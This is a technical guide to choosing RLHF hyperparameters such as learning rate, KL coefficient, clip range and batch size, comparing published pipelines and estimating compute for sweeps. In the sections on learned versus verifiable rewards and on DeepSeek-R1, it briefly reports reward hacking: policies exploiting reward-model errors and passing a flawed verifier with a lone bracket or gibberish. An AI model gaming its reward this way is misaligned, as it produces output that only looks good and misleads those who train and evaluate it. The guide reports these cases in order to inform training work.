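# Choosing and tuning hyperparameters in reinforcement learning from human feedback

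## How an RLHF run works and what its settings control

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on scores given to its own answers. People compare answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The language model then writes new answers, the second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Companies use RLHF to turn a model that merely continues text into one that follows instructions. Before a run starts, someone has to set a dozen or so hyperparameters, which are numbers that affect the outcome but are not learned during training. They determine how far each update moves the model's weights, how many answers go into an update, how long an answer may be and how strongly training limits drift from the starting model.

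Much of the later work on RLHF follows the pipeline in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that hired labelers wrote. Labelers then ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, its score for the answer. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. The first answer's score minus the second's is the log odds that a labeler prefers the first, so the model predicts that labelers will prefer an answer that scores 1 point higher about 73% of the time. Finally, OpenAI trained the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning, using the reward model to score its answers.

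The language model being trained is called the policy. A frozen copy, usually of the policy at the start of the run, is called the reference model, and the distance between the two shows how far training has moved the policy. The two most widely used algorithms are proximal policy optimization (PPO), from 2017, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a lighter variant from 2024.

### The loop, step by step

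A run repeats the same steps hundreds or thousands of times. This section follows the order of the PPO training loop that Lambert gives in *Lecture 4* of a course on RLHF, and introduces each setting at the step where it takes effect.

1. Draw prompts from the dataset. The number of prompts is a setting.
2. Sample answers from the policy. Each sampled answer is a rollout, and the group size is the number of rollouts per prompt. Temperature flattens or sharpens the next-token probabilities during sampling, and the maximum length cuts off answers that run on.
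3. Score every rollout. Answers that hit the length limit need a rule of their own here; *Tulu 3* (2024), the account of an openly documented training pipeline, gave them a penalty of 10 points. In PPO the KL coefficient β also acts at this step, as a deduction for drift from the reference model.
4. Turn scores into advantages. An advantage is how much better an answer did than some baseline, and its sign decides whether the update makes the answer more or less likely.
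5. Take one or more gradient steps. The learning rate scales each step, the clip range limits how much a token can contribute once its probability has moved, and the number of updates sets how often the policy trains before fresh rollouts arrive. In GRPO β acts here, inside the loss.
6. Copy the new weights to the machines that generate answers, discard the rollouts and start again.

Batch size is ambiguous because some people count prompts and others count rollouts. In the mathematics runs in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), each update used 48 prompts with 16 answers each, or 768 rollouts. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, sampled 16 answers to each of 512 prompts and split the resulting 8,192 rollouts into 16 updates. Its settings list both a prompt batch and a mini-batch of 512, but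 the mini-batch figure must count rollouts, because 8,192 divided by 16 is 512. Both projects scored answers with an automatic check.

During sampling, the system stores the probability of every token it writes. During the gradient steps, it recomputes those probabilities under the current weights. The importance ratio is the new probability divided by the stored one. It equals 1 at the first update and moves away from 1 as further updates reuse the same rollouts. With a single update per round of sampling, as in the run that introduced GRPO, the clip range has no effect. This is exactly true only if the two computations agree, and they often don't because generation and training run on different software. The mismatch can make a run underperform, and none of the usual settings will fix it. Khatri and colleagues computed the model's last layer at higher numerical precision to reduce the mismatch,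 and their estimate of the final pass rate rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

### The objectives

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) subtracted a penalty for drift from the learned score, and RLHF has mostly kept that form:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left( r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right)$$

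Here x is a prompt from the dataset D, y an answer, θ the policy's weights, π_θ(y | x) the probability that the policy gives to the answer, π_ref the same for the reference model, and r the score. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. The coefficient β sets how much score an answer loses for a given rise in its log-probability over the reference model's. At β = 0.05, a rise of 20 takes away one point. β means little without the scale of the scores, since doubling every score halves the penalty's relative weight. In practice this dependence may be milder, as *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found PPO quite robust to differences in the output range of its learned reward models.

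This objective states the goal. PPO supplies the steps towards it, by maximizing a clipped objective over the stored rollouts:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t \min( \kappa_t A_t,\; \rho_t A_t ), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here t indexes the tokens, y_t is the token at position t, y_{<t} is the tokens before it, π_old is the policy that wrote the answer, ρ_t is the importance ratio and A_t is the advantage. The clipped ratio κ_t equals ρ_t when ρ_t lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise equals the nearer bound. PPO estimates A_t with a value model, a separate network that predicts the remaining reward at each token. The answer's score is added at the last token, a KL penalty is subtracted at every token, and the value model helps assign credit to earlier tokens. This setup takes a lot of memory. For a policy of 7 billion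 parameters, Lambert counts four models of about 14 gigabytes each (policy, value model, reference model and reward model), not including the memory needed for training itself.

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value model and compares each answer with its siblings:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

R_i is the score of the i-th of G answers to the prompt, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all G scores. Every token of that answer gets the same advantage, and the clipped objective is the same as in PPO. The KL penalty becomes a separate term in the loss instead of part of the score. Because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores, β sets the weight of the KL penalty relative to normalized advantages in GRPO, but relative to raw scores in PPO. A value of β that works in one algorithm therefore can't be assumed to work in the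 other.

### One update by hand

Suppose the policy writes four answers to an arithmetic problem, and an automatic check gives the first a 1 and the other three a 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The formula in Lambert's lecture computes the standard deviation by dividing by G, the number of answers, but the accompanying code calls a PyTorch function that divides by G − 1 by default. With four answers, the code's advantages are 1.5 and −0.5, about 13% smaller in magnitude. The difference shrinks as groups get larger.

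One token in the correct answer had a probability of 0.20 when the policy wrote the answer. After some updates on the same rollouts, its probability is 0.26, a ratio of 1.3. With ε = 0.2, the upper bound is 1.2. The advantage is 1.73, so the unclipped term is 1.3 × 1.73 = 2.25 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08. The objective takes the smaller, 2.08, which does not depend on the weights, so the token contributes no gradient. The clip does not pull the probability back, and gradients from other tokens can still push it further past the bound because they change the same weights.

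The result is different for a token with the same ratio of 1.3 in one of the wrong answers. Its unclipped term is −0.75 and its clipped term is −0.69. The objective uses the smaller, unclipped term, so the gradient lowers the token's probability at full strength. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) designed this asymmetry deliberately in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, so that the clip ignores a change in the ratio only when the change would improve the objective.

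GRPO's KL term still acts on the clipped token, but weakly. If β is 0.04, as in DeepSeekMath, and the reference model also gives the token a probability of 0.20, the pull on the token's log-probability is about 0.009. The upward push was 2.08 just before the token reached the clipping bound.

### Why a bad setting does more damage here

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training data, so a step that is too large can make the next batch worse. In supervised training, such a step makes the loss jump, but the dataset is fixed and the model often recovers. If an overlarge step leaves a policy giving nearly the same answer every time, the next group of answers gets nearly identical scores. The advantages then vanish, along with the gradient that might have corrected the policy. Something similar began to happen in DAPO's first runs, which used verifiable rewards. Entropy,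 the spread of the next-token probabilities, fell quickly, and some groups became almost uniform. Plain GRPO took the 32-billion-parameter model to 30 points on AIME 2024, a school mathematics contest. The same model reached 50 after changes to the clip range, loss averaging, the treatment of overlong answers and prompt filtering.

The gradient is also much noisier than in supervised learning, by orders of magnitude according to Lambert, because it comes from a sample of answers that each get a single score for perhaps thousands of tokens. A setting that looks fine on average can fail on an unlucky series of batches, and training then has to continue from the policy those batches produced.

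The reward model's score only stands in for what people want. Past some point, the score can keep rising while the true quality of the answers falls, which is called overoptimization. A more aggressive setting may simply reach that point sooner, and its higher score on the training curve will make it look like the better choice.

### Learned and verifiable rewards

Much of the recent evidence on settings comes from runs that replace the reward model with a verifiable reward, a score from an automatic check such as whether the final answer matches or a unit test passes. Tulu 3 describes this as replacing r in the objective above with a checking function. DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO, falls between the two approaches because it trained a reward model on rule-based judgments of correctness instead of human preferences.

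Findings about the KL coefficient, β, may not transfer between runs that use a learned reward model and runs that check answers exactly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) set β to zero in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They argue that RLHF needs a penalty to keep the policy near the answers its reward model saw in training, because the reward model is accurate only there, while a rule that checks the final answer is right everywhere. DAPO also drops the penalty, for a different reason: a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Neither argument justifies β = 0 with a learned reward. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found that a smaller β helped with its largest reward models, at 70 billion parameters, but not with smaller ones. That result concerns the quality of the reward model, so it doesn't apply to runs with an exact check.

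The case for β = 0 is incomplete even when rewards are verifiable. Tulu 3 lowered β in PPO runs on school arithmetic with an exact check, and as the policy drifted further, its average score over all evaluations usually dropped (one set of runs went the other way). So the penalty also protects abilities that the reward doesn't test, which an exact check can't do. Checks can also be wrong. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared several verifiers for mathematics, using GPT-4o as the judge of true correctness. With a small model fine-tuned to verify answers, the training reward diverged from the judge's after about 450 iterations, because the policy had learned that a lone bracket or a long run of gibberish could pass. The rule-based verifier continued to agree with the judge. A KL penalty is only a partial defence against such errors because it limits how far the policy moves but not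 in which direction, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves for an idealized case. Whether a borrowed setting is suitable therefore depends on whether the scorer stays accurate on the outputs the policy will come to produce, and the label "verifiable" is only a rough guide to that.

Group size may transfer badly between 0/1 rewards and reward-model scores for a more mechanical reason. With 0/1 rewards, every response in a group often gets the same score, and the group then provides no learning signal. Reward-model scores almost never tie, but GRPO's normalization inflates trivial differences between them. Scores of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99 produce advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, nearly as large as those for a clear success and a clear failure. Ratios and clipping are computed the same way under both kinds of reward.

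### What "sensitive" means

The sensitivity of a setting is the loss in final quality when the setting moves by a stated factor from its best value. If Q(h) is the final quality at value h, h* the best value and c the factor, then

$$S_c = Q(h^*) - \min\big( Q(h^*/c),\; Q(c\,h^*) \big)$$

This idea of sensitivity resembles the learning-rate sensitivity in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), a pretraining study that measured how far the final loss strays from its optimum across a thousandfold range of learning rates. Calling a setting sensitive means little without the factor by which it was changed, since every setting is sensitive if changed enough. Reporting the effects of increases and decreases separately also helps, because one often does more damage than the other.

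In their original PPO tests, Schulman and colleagues trained simulated robots with rewards from the simulator and scored the results on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 the best result. The best clip range, ε = 0.2, scored 0.82. Halving it lowered the score by 0.06, and raising it by half lowered the score by 0.12. In a variant that replaced the clip with a fixed KL penalty (measured from the policy that did the sampling, not from a reference model), the best penalty coefficient was β = 3, and a tenfold cut lowered the score by 0.10. For the same proportional change, ε affected the score much more than β did. With three seeds per task, gaps of a few hundredths could be noise, and *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that such figures apply only to the tasks they were measured on. For language models, the practitioner's guide *What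 Broke & Why* (2026) ranks the learning-rate schedule and the clip range as the most sensitive settings.

Final quality has to be measured with held-out evaluations or human judgment, since the training reward can mislead. It also depends on when the run stops. Khatri and colleagues fit a curve to each run that separates the performance level it is approaching from how quickly it gets there. In their verifiable-reward experiments, the choice of loss and the batch size changed the level, while the method of normalizing advantages mostly changed the speed. A short run is not enough to distinguish a slow setting from a bad one, so sensitivity figures need to be reported with their compute budgets.

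## Starting values: the settings published pipelines used

Most people who set up an RLHF run start with someone else's published settings. The table below gives nine sets, from 2019 to 2026. OpenAI produced the first three. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* trained a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize texts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained larger models to summarize Reddit posts, and InstructGPT followed in 2022. That same year, Anthropic trained an assistant to be helpful and harmless. Meta described its chat models in *Llama 2* (2023).

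The other four rows use GRPO or a variant of it. They are *DeepSeekMath*, *DAPO*, the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026). *Interaction-as-a-Judge* is a research experiment, not a company's account of a released model.

Learning rates are in units of 10⁻⁶. A sampling round is all the text the policy generates before its weights change. "n/s" means the description of the training settings gives no value. A dash marks PPO runs, which do not compare answers in groups. The PPO runs subtract the KL penalty from the reward, while the GRPO runs that have a penalty add it to the loss.

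| Pipeline | Policy size | Reward | Learning rate (millionths) | Rollouts per sampling round | Group size | Updates per round | Clip range ε | KL coefficient β | Longest answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019 | 0.77B | learned | 14.1 (style); 7.07 (summaries) | 1,024 (style); 512 (summaries) | – | 4 | code default | adaptive (style); 0.1 or 0.03 (summaries) | 24 (style); 75 (summaries) |
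| *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020 | 1.3B; 6.7B | learned | 15; 7 | 512; 256 | – | 4 passes | n/s | 0.05 | n/s |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 1.3B; 6B; 175B | learned | chosen by sweep, 2.55 to 25.5 | 512 | – | 8 | 0.2 | 0.02 | about 1,000 |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | 13M to 52B | learned | 1% of the pretraining rate | n/s | – | 1, 2 or 4 passes | 0.2 | 0.001 | 128 (32 in some runs) |
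| *Llama 2*, 2023 | 7B to 70B | learned | 1 | 512 | – | 8 | 0.2 | 0.01 (7B, 13B); 0.005 (34B, 70B) | n/s |
| *DeepSeekMath*, 2024 | 7B | learned from rule-based judgments | 1 | 1,024 (unit n/s) | 64 | 1 | n/s | 0.04 | 1,024 |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, first RL stage, 2025 | 671B | verifiable, plus a language-consistency score | 3 | 8,192 | 16 | 16 | 10 | 0.001 | 32,768 |
| *DAPO*, 2025 | 32B | verifiable | 1 | 8,192 | 16 | 16 | 0.2 down, 0.28 up | none | 20,480 |
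| *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, 2026 | 9B | based on code or on interaction, in separate runs | 1 | 3,072 | 8 | 1 or 8 (unit n/s) | 0.2 down, 0.28 up | none | 65,536 |

### What has held steady and what has moved

From Llama 2 on, every policy in the table was trained with a learning rate of 1e-6 or 3e-6. The highest rate in the table, from 2020, is only 15 times the lowest. Outside the table, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) still used a higher rate for PPO, 1e-5, with 512 rollouts in 4 minibatches, a β of 0.1 and dialogue answers of up to 256 tokens.

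Model size does not explain the fall in learning rates. OpenAI trained a 6.7-billion-parameter policy at a learning rate of 7 millionths in 2020, and Meta trained one of 7 billion at 1 millionth in 2023. OpenAI also made more updates. Its model wrote a million summaries in rounds of 256 and trained on each round four times, for at least 15,600 updates, while Llama 2's models got between 1,600 and 3,200. Both runs used a form of the Adam optimizer, which moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each update, so the sum of the learning rates is a crude limit on how far a weight can move. That limit is about 0.055 for OpenAI's model, if its decaying rate ended at zero, and between 0.0016 and 0.0032 for Meta's. OpenAI's limit is therefore at least 17 times Meta's, although its learning rate was only 7 times as high. When copying a learning rate, it helps to check the number of updates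 as well.

The agreement on 1 millionth is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the runs are not independent. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* describes its settings as fairly standard for DAPO, and other projects take theirs from DeepSeekMath. Some of the original values received little testing. OpenAI chose its 2020 learning rates after a little experimentation and a rough extrapolation across model sizes, although it had swept at least seven learning rates for the reward model. InstructGPT's policy rates, however, came from a sweep.

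The clip range has varied even less. Apart from DeepSeek-R1, every pipeline in the table that gives a number uses 0.2 on the lower side and either 0.2 or 0.28 on the upper side.

Batches have grown from 64 rollouts per update in InstructGPT and Llama 2 to 512 in DAPO and DeepSeek-R1, and 768 in Khatri and colleagues' mathematics runs. Answer length has changed far more, from 24 tokens to 65,536. If every answer reached its limit, one sampling round would contain about 25,000 tokens in OpenAI's 2019 style runs and about 168 million in DAPO. Settings from those 2019 runs were therefore used with several thousand times less text per round than DAPO's.

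### When the KL term began to disappear

In runs with a learned reward, β is mostly between 0.005 and 0.1. Anthropic's 0.001 is the exception, and it shows that near-zero penalties were used before the current reasoning models. The KL divergence in Anthropic's runs typically stayed below 100 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward. A difference of 0.1 points moves the predicted preference between two answers from 50% to 52.5%. Anthropic suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary, but it also found that its reward models became less reliable as the policy reached higher scores. Its runs are therefore weak evidence for dropping the penalty when the reward is learned.

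Pipelines with verifiable rewards began removing the KL penalty entirely in early 2025. DAPO dropped it in March, and *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's account of its reasoning models, followed in June. Mistral argued that under GRPO the policy moves far from the reference model with or without the penalty, and did not think the penalty was worth the compute needed to run the reference model.

Some pipelines still use the KL term. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) sets the coefficient to 0.001, and some projects use DeepSeekMath's value of 0.04.

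DeepSeek-R1's β of 0.001 needs care for a different reason. The second stage of training kept most of the first stage's settings and lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used its preference-based reward models only in the last 400. It had found that longer training on those rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors. The short duration therefore provided some of the protection that a larger β might have provided, and a long run with a learned reward would lack that protection if it copied the 0.001.

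The table supports two different sets of values for a first run. For PPO with a learned reward, a learning rate of 1e-6, 512 rollouts in 8 updates, a clip range of 0.2 and a β of about 0.01 on normalized scores closely follow Llama 2. For GRPO with a verifiable reward, the closest to a standard is a learning rate of 1e-6, 512 rollouts per update with 16 answers per prompt, a clip range of 0.2 below and 0.28 above, and a β of zero or 0.001. Both sets are starting points for a search, as the table doesn't show that either is best for a new model or dataset.

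### Batches: prompts, answers and steps

DAPO and DeepSeek-R1 both use 16 answers to each of 32 prompts per update. This is hard to see because they report it in different units. DAPO lists a mini-batch of 512, which counts rollouts, while DeepSeek-R1 lists 32 questions per step.

*RLEP* (2025), which adds replay of earlier answers to DAPO-style training, gives DAPO's mini-batch as 32. That is also correct, since it counts prompts. RLEP's configuration file lists this value as `ppo_mini_batch_size`, so the field counts prompts there. If someone enters DAPO's published 512, which counts answers, in that field with 512 prompts per round, each round makes one update instead of 16, so the clip range has almost no effect.

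Even a twofold error in the number of prompts per update can matter. When RLEP raised it from 32 to 64, with verifiable rewards and without DAPO's prompt filter, the policy learned more slowly at first but ended with higher accuracy.

Some published settings are ambiguous because the papers don't make clear whether a batch size counts prompts or answers. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* samples 8 answers to each of 384 prompts and lists a minibatch of 384. If that number counts prompts, there is one update per round and the two clip bounds have no effect. If it counts answers, there are eight updates and the bounds take effect. DeepSeekMath samples 64 answers per question and lists a batch of 1,024, which could mean 1,024 answers to 16 questions or 65,536 answers to 1,024 questions. The smaller reading is more plausible, but the description does not confirm it.

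"Step" also means different things in different papers. In DeepSeek-R1 a step is a single update of the policy, and 400 steps cover 25 rounds of sampling. DAPO raises its learning rate gradually over the first 20 "rollout steps", which are rounds of sampling and contain 320 updates in total. Someone who mistook these for 20 updates would end the warm-up during the second round.

### What β multiplies

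A published β is incomplete without the place where the penalty enters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that there are more versions than PPO's penalty in the reward and GRPO's in the loss. Written out for an answer y of |y| tokens, those two forms are

$$r(x,y) - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \ell_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \left( \min(\rho_t A_t,\; \kappa_t A_t) - \beta D_t \right)$$

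where ℓ_t is the log-probability of token t under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, D_t is the estimated KL divergence at token t and the other symbols are those of the PPO objective. The first form adds up the drift over the whole answer. The second averages it.

The difference grows with response length. If the policy has drifted by 0.01 nats per token, the drift adds up to 0.5 nats over a 50-token summary, and a β of 0.05 in the reward deducts only 0.025 points. Over a 10,000-token chain of reasoning, the drift adds up to 100 nats and the same β deducts 5 points, five times the gap between a right and a wrong answer when the reward is 1 or 0. In the averaged loss, the penalty is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 per token at both lengths. A β from OpenAI's summarization runs could therefore overwhelm the reward in a long reasoning run, while the effect of a β from a GRPO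 run depends much less on length.

An implementation that includes the penalty in the reward can penalize each token for its own drift or subtract the whole penalty at the end of the answer. The totals are equal if later rewards are not discounted, but the per-token penalty gives the value model information about where the drift occurred. Averaging the penalty over the answer's tokens instead of summing it weakens β by a factor of the answer's length. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* describes its penalty in usable detail, giving the coefficient, the type of estimator, and that the penalty is kept out of the reward.

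How far a given β lets the policy drift also depends on the reference model. In its summarization runs, OpenAI penalized drift from the supervised model that training started from. DeepSeek replaced R1's reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty applied only to drift since the last replacement. Over a long run, the policy could move much further than the same β would allow with a fixed reference.

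The effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* rescaled the scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* shifted them so that human-written summaries averaged 0, and did not mention rescaling their spread. Both projects summarized Reddit posts, with β at 0.03 in 2019 and 0.05 in 2020, but these values are not comparable. If the later reward model's scores had a standard deviation of 2, its β of 0.05 would correspond to 0.025 on the earlier scale, a looser penalty than the earlier 0.03. Meta normalized Llama 2's scores partly to balance them against the KL penalty.

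GRPO's normalization removes most of the effect of reward scale. DAPO gives a correct answer 1 point and a wrong one −1, while other pipelines use 1 and 0, but the normalized advantages are the same.

### Clip ranges that cannot be compared

DeepSeek-R1 used a clip range of 10, far above the common value of 0.2. This sets the bounds on the importance ratio at −9 and 11, but the ratio is never negative, so the lower bound has no effect. The upper bound stops a token's gradient only when the answer is above average and the token has become more than 11 times as likely as it was when the policy generated it. DeepSeek reports that lower values cut off the gradients of many tokens and made the model worse, and that higher values could make training unstable. DAPO trained successfully with a lower clip range of 0.2 and an upper one of 0.28, on rounds of the same size and also with verifiable rewards.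 The two models differ about 20-fold in parameter count and were trained with different software, so the published settings alone do not explain why such different values both worked.

Some algorithms clip a single ratio for the whole answer, usually the geometric mean of the token ratios, instead of clipping each token's ratio. Their clip ranges have to be far smaller, because averaging cancels most of the variation. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the mean of those logarithms has a standard deviation of 0.1/√1,000, or about 0.003. A clip range of 0.2 is then about two standard deviations for a token but more than sixty for the answer, so it would never clip the answer's ratio. A range of 0.003 applied to single tokens would put about 98% of their ratios outside the interval. Real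 token ratios are not independent, so the exact numbers differ, but whole-answer ratios still need a separate clip range.

### What happens when values travel

*Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026) shows how a setting becomes a default. It takes its learning rate of 1e-6 and β of 0.04 from DeepSeekMath, but it trains a different model, Mistral 7B, and uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. A step of the same size affects those matrices differently than it would the full weights. The batch size is 4, with 16 answers per prompt. If the batch size counts prompts, each update averages over 64 answers, compared with at least 1,024 in DeepSeekMath, so the same learning rate is applied to a noisier gradient.

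*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) tested DeepSeekMath's β and learning rate in its own GRPO runs, evaluated on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Raising β to DeepSeekMath's value of 0.04 made the model significantly worse. DeepSeekMath's learning rate of 1e-6 gave steadier training than a larger rate, but lower accuracy. These results come from one setup and don't show that 0.04 was wrong for DeepSeekMath, but they do show that a value that works in one paper can hurt performance in another run of the same algorithm.

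A pipeline can also borrow only part of a recipe. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* keeps DAPO's learning rate and clip range but switches off the filter that discards prompts whose answers all get the same score. When ByteDance and Tsinghua added DAPO's changes to GRPO one at a time, that filter came last and brought the largest gain, from 42 to 50 points on AIME 2024, though the order of the additions may have affected the size of each gain. *Interaction-as-a-Judge*'s run is also much shorter, at 35 steps, so DAPO's warm-up of 20 rounds would have taken up more than half of it.

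Lists of hyperparameters often leave out the rule for choosing the final model. Meta used evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop training Llama 2. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* kept the checkpoint with the highest reward or pass rate on validation data, and OpenAI chose InstructGPT's final checkpoints by human ratings. Such a rule can make an aggressive learning rate look safe, because a run that deteriorates late still leaves a good earlier checkpoint. Someone who uses the same settings but keeps the last checkpoint may get a worse model.

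## What one run costs and how to pay for a sweep

Improving on published settings takes a sweep, a set of runs that differ only in the settings being tested. Sweeps take more compute in RLHF than in supervised training because each run has to generate its own training data. Compute is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.

### Counting operations

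A forward pass takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, since each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 6, with 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass that computes the gradients. One step of PPO with a learned reward therefore costs about

$$F = T \left( 2N_\pi + 2N_r + 2N_{\text{ref}} + 2N_V + E\,(6N_\pi + 6N_V) \right)$$

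operations. T is the number of generated tokens, E is the number of training passes over them, and the four N's are the sizes of the policy, reward model, reference model and value model. In order, the terms stand for generation, scoring, the reference model's pass, the value model's predictions, and the gradient steps on the policy and value model. If all four models have N parameters and E is 1, the total is 20N per token. With four passes, as in OpenAI's 2020 summarization runs, it is 56N.

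GRPO has no value model, and an automatic check takes almost no compute compared with a reward model. That leaves 2N for sampling, 2N for the reference model and 6N for training, or 10N in total, which is the count in both *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) and *sGPO* (2026). The total rises to 12N if the software recomputes the sampling policy's probabilities in a separate pass, and falls to 8N without a KL penalty, because the reference model no longer has to run. Published totals often include different passes. *Neural Thickets* (2026) counts 14N for PPO, with one forward pass each for the policy, reference model and value model, and none for a reward model.

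### Why generation takes most of the time

Generation accounts for only a tenth of the operations in the 20N count but takes most of the wall-clock time. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RLHFSpec*, reported that it took more than 68% of the time in a loop with a learned reward model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism*, measured 64% to 82% with an 8-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with checkable answers.

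The policy generates one token at a time, and for each token the GPUs read all of the policy's weights from memory. With 7 billion parameters, they read about 14 gigabytes to do 14 billion operations, and the reading takes much longer than the arithmetic. During scoring and training the whole answer already exists, so the GPUs can process thousands of tokens for each read of the weights. Generating many answers at once also spreads each read over more tokens. On Zhao and colleagues' eight GPUs, one decoding step took 15.4 milliseconds for a single answer and 24.4 milliseconds for 128, so generating 128 times as many tokens took only 1.6 times as long.

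That benefit disappears as answers finish. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, Zhao and colleagues found that each GPU's output fell from 13.71 trillion operations per second to 0.11 trillion by the end of the round. Depending on the length limit, the system spent between 46% and 82% of its generation time on the last unfinished answer.

The balance therefore depends heavily on answer length. In the first verifiable-reward stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), generation took 37% of the time for an 8-billion-parameter model and 23% for a 30-billion-parameter model. In the second stage, which used longer reasoning, generation took 81% and 87%, respectively.

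Scoring with a reward model takes a smaller share of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) breaks down a PPO step for a 70-billion-parameter model into 30 to 45 seconds of generation, 5 to 8 of reward scoring, 4 to 6 for the reference model and 8 to 12 for four passes of gradient steps, though these look like typical values rather than measurements. The update cannot start until every answer has a score, and careless batching can make that wait several times longer. In *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?*, Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy (2026) tested small reward models on a laptop GPU and found that padding short answers to match long ones cut throughput by a factor of 3.5 to 4. Grouping answers of similar length removed the slowdown.

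An operation count alone is a poor guide to what a run costs. The GRPO run in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* needed about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, which an NVIDIA A100 could do in 24 minutes at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. The logged steps took 5.7 hours, although some of that time may have gone to calls to a judge model, which the count leaves out. Khatri and colleagues, who used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, assigned 64 of their 80 GPUs to generation and 16 to training. In this setup, generation needs 2N operations per token and training needs 6N, where N is the number of model parameters. If both groups of GPUs were equally busy, an operation in generation used about 12 times as much GPU time as one in training.

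### A budget for sixty runs

Testing every combination of five learning rates, four KL coefficients and three seeds takes 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 runs, for example when tuning a 7-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size.

In *OPPO*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained this combination of models with PPO on eight H200 GPUs. With a standard PPO library, the policy took 4,300 minutes, or 573 GPU-hours, to reach their target score. Sixty such runs would take 34,400 GPU-hours, or about six months on one eight-GPU machine.

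Other runs with learned rewards used less compute. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) reports 24 to 48 hours on four H100s for PPO on policies of similar size, compressed to 4 bits per weight, and *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) reports 26 hours on four A100s for GRPO. At 100 GPU-hours per run, the same sweep takes 6,000 GPU-hours. Compute rises quickly with model size. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models on programming tasks, a six-run sweep took about 3,650 GPU-hours at 7 billion parameters and 67,600 at 32 billion.

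The table applies some common shortcuts to the 34,400-hour sweep. Successive halving gives every candidate a short run, drops the worse half and doubles the length for the rest. Here 20 candidates run to a quarter of full length, 10 continue to half length and 5 run to full length.

| Plan | Equivalent full runs | GPU-hours | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid, three seeds | 60 | 34,400 | – |
| Full grid with generation and scoring overlapped | 60, at 307 hours each | 18,400 | 16,000 |
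| One seed for all 20 combinations, two more for the best four | 28 | 16,100 | 18,300 |
| Best learning rate first, then best β, three seeds each | 24 | 13,800 | 20,600 |
| Successive halving with one seed, restarting each time | 15 | 8,600 | 25,800 |
| Successive halving with one seed, resuming from checkpoints | 10 | 5,700 | 28,700 |

The second row uses an improvement from Yan and colleagues, whose system starts scoring an answer while the policy is still writing it and carries the slowest answers over to the next step. The reward curves stayed nearly identical, so this shortcut compromises the results least. It can also be combined with the others, and halving with checkpoints would then take about 3,100 GPU-hours.

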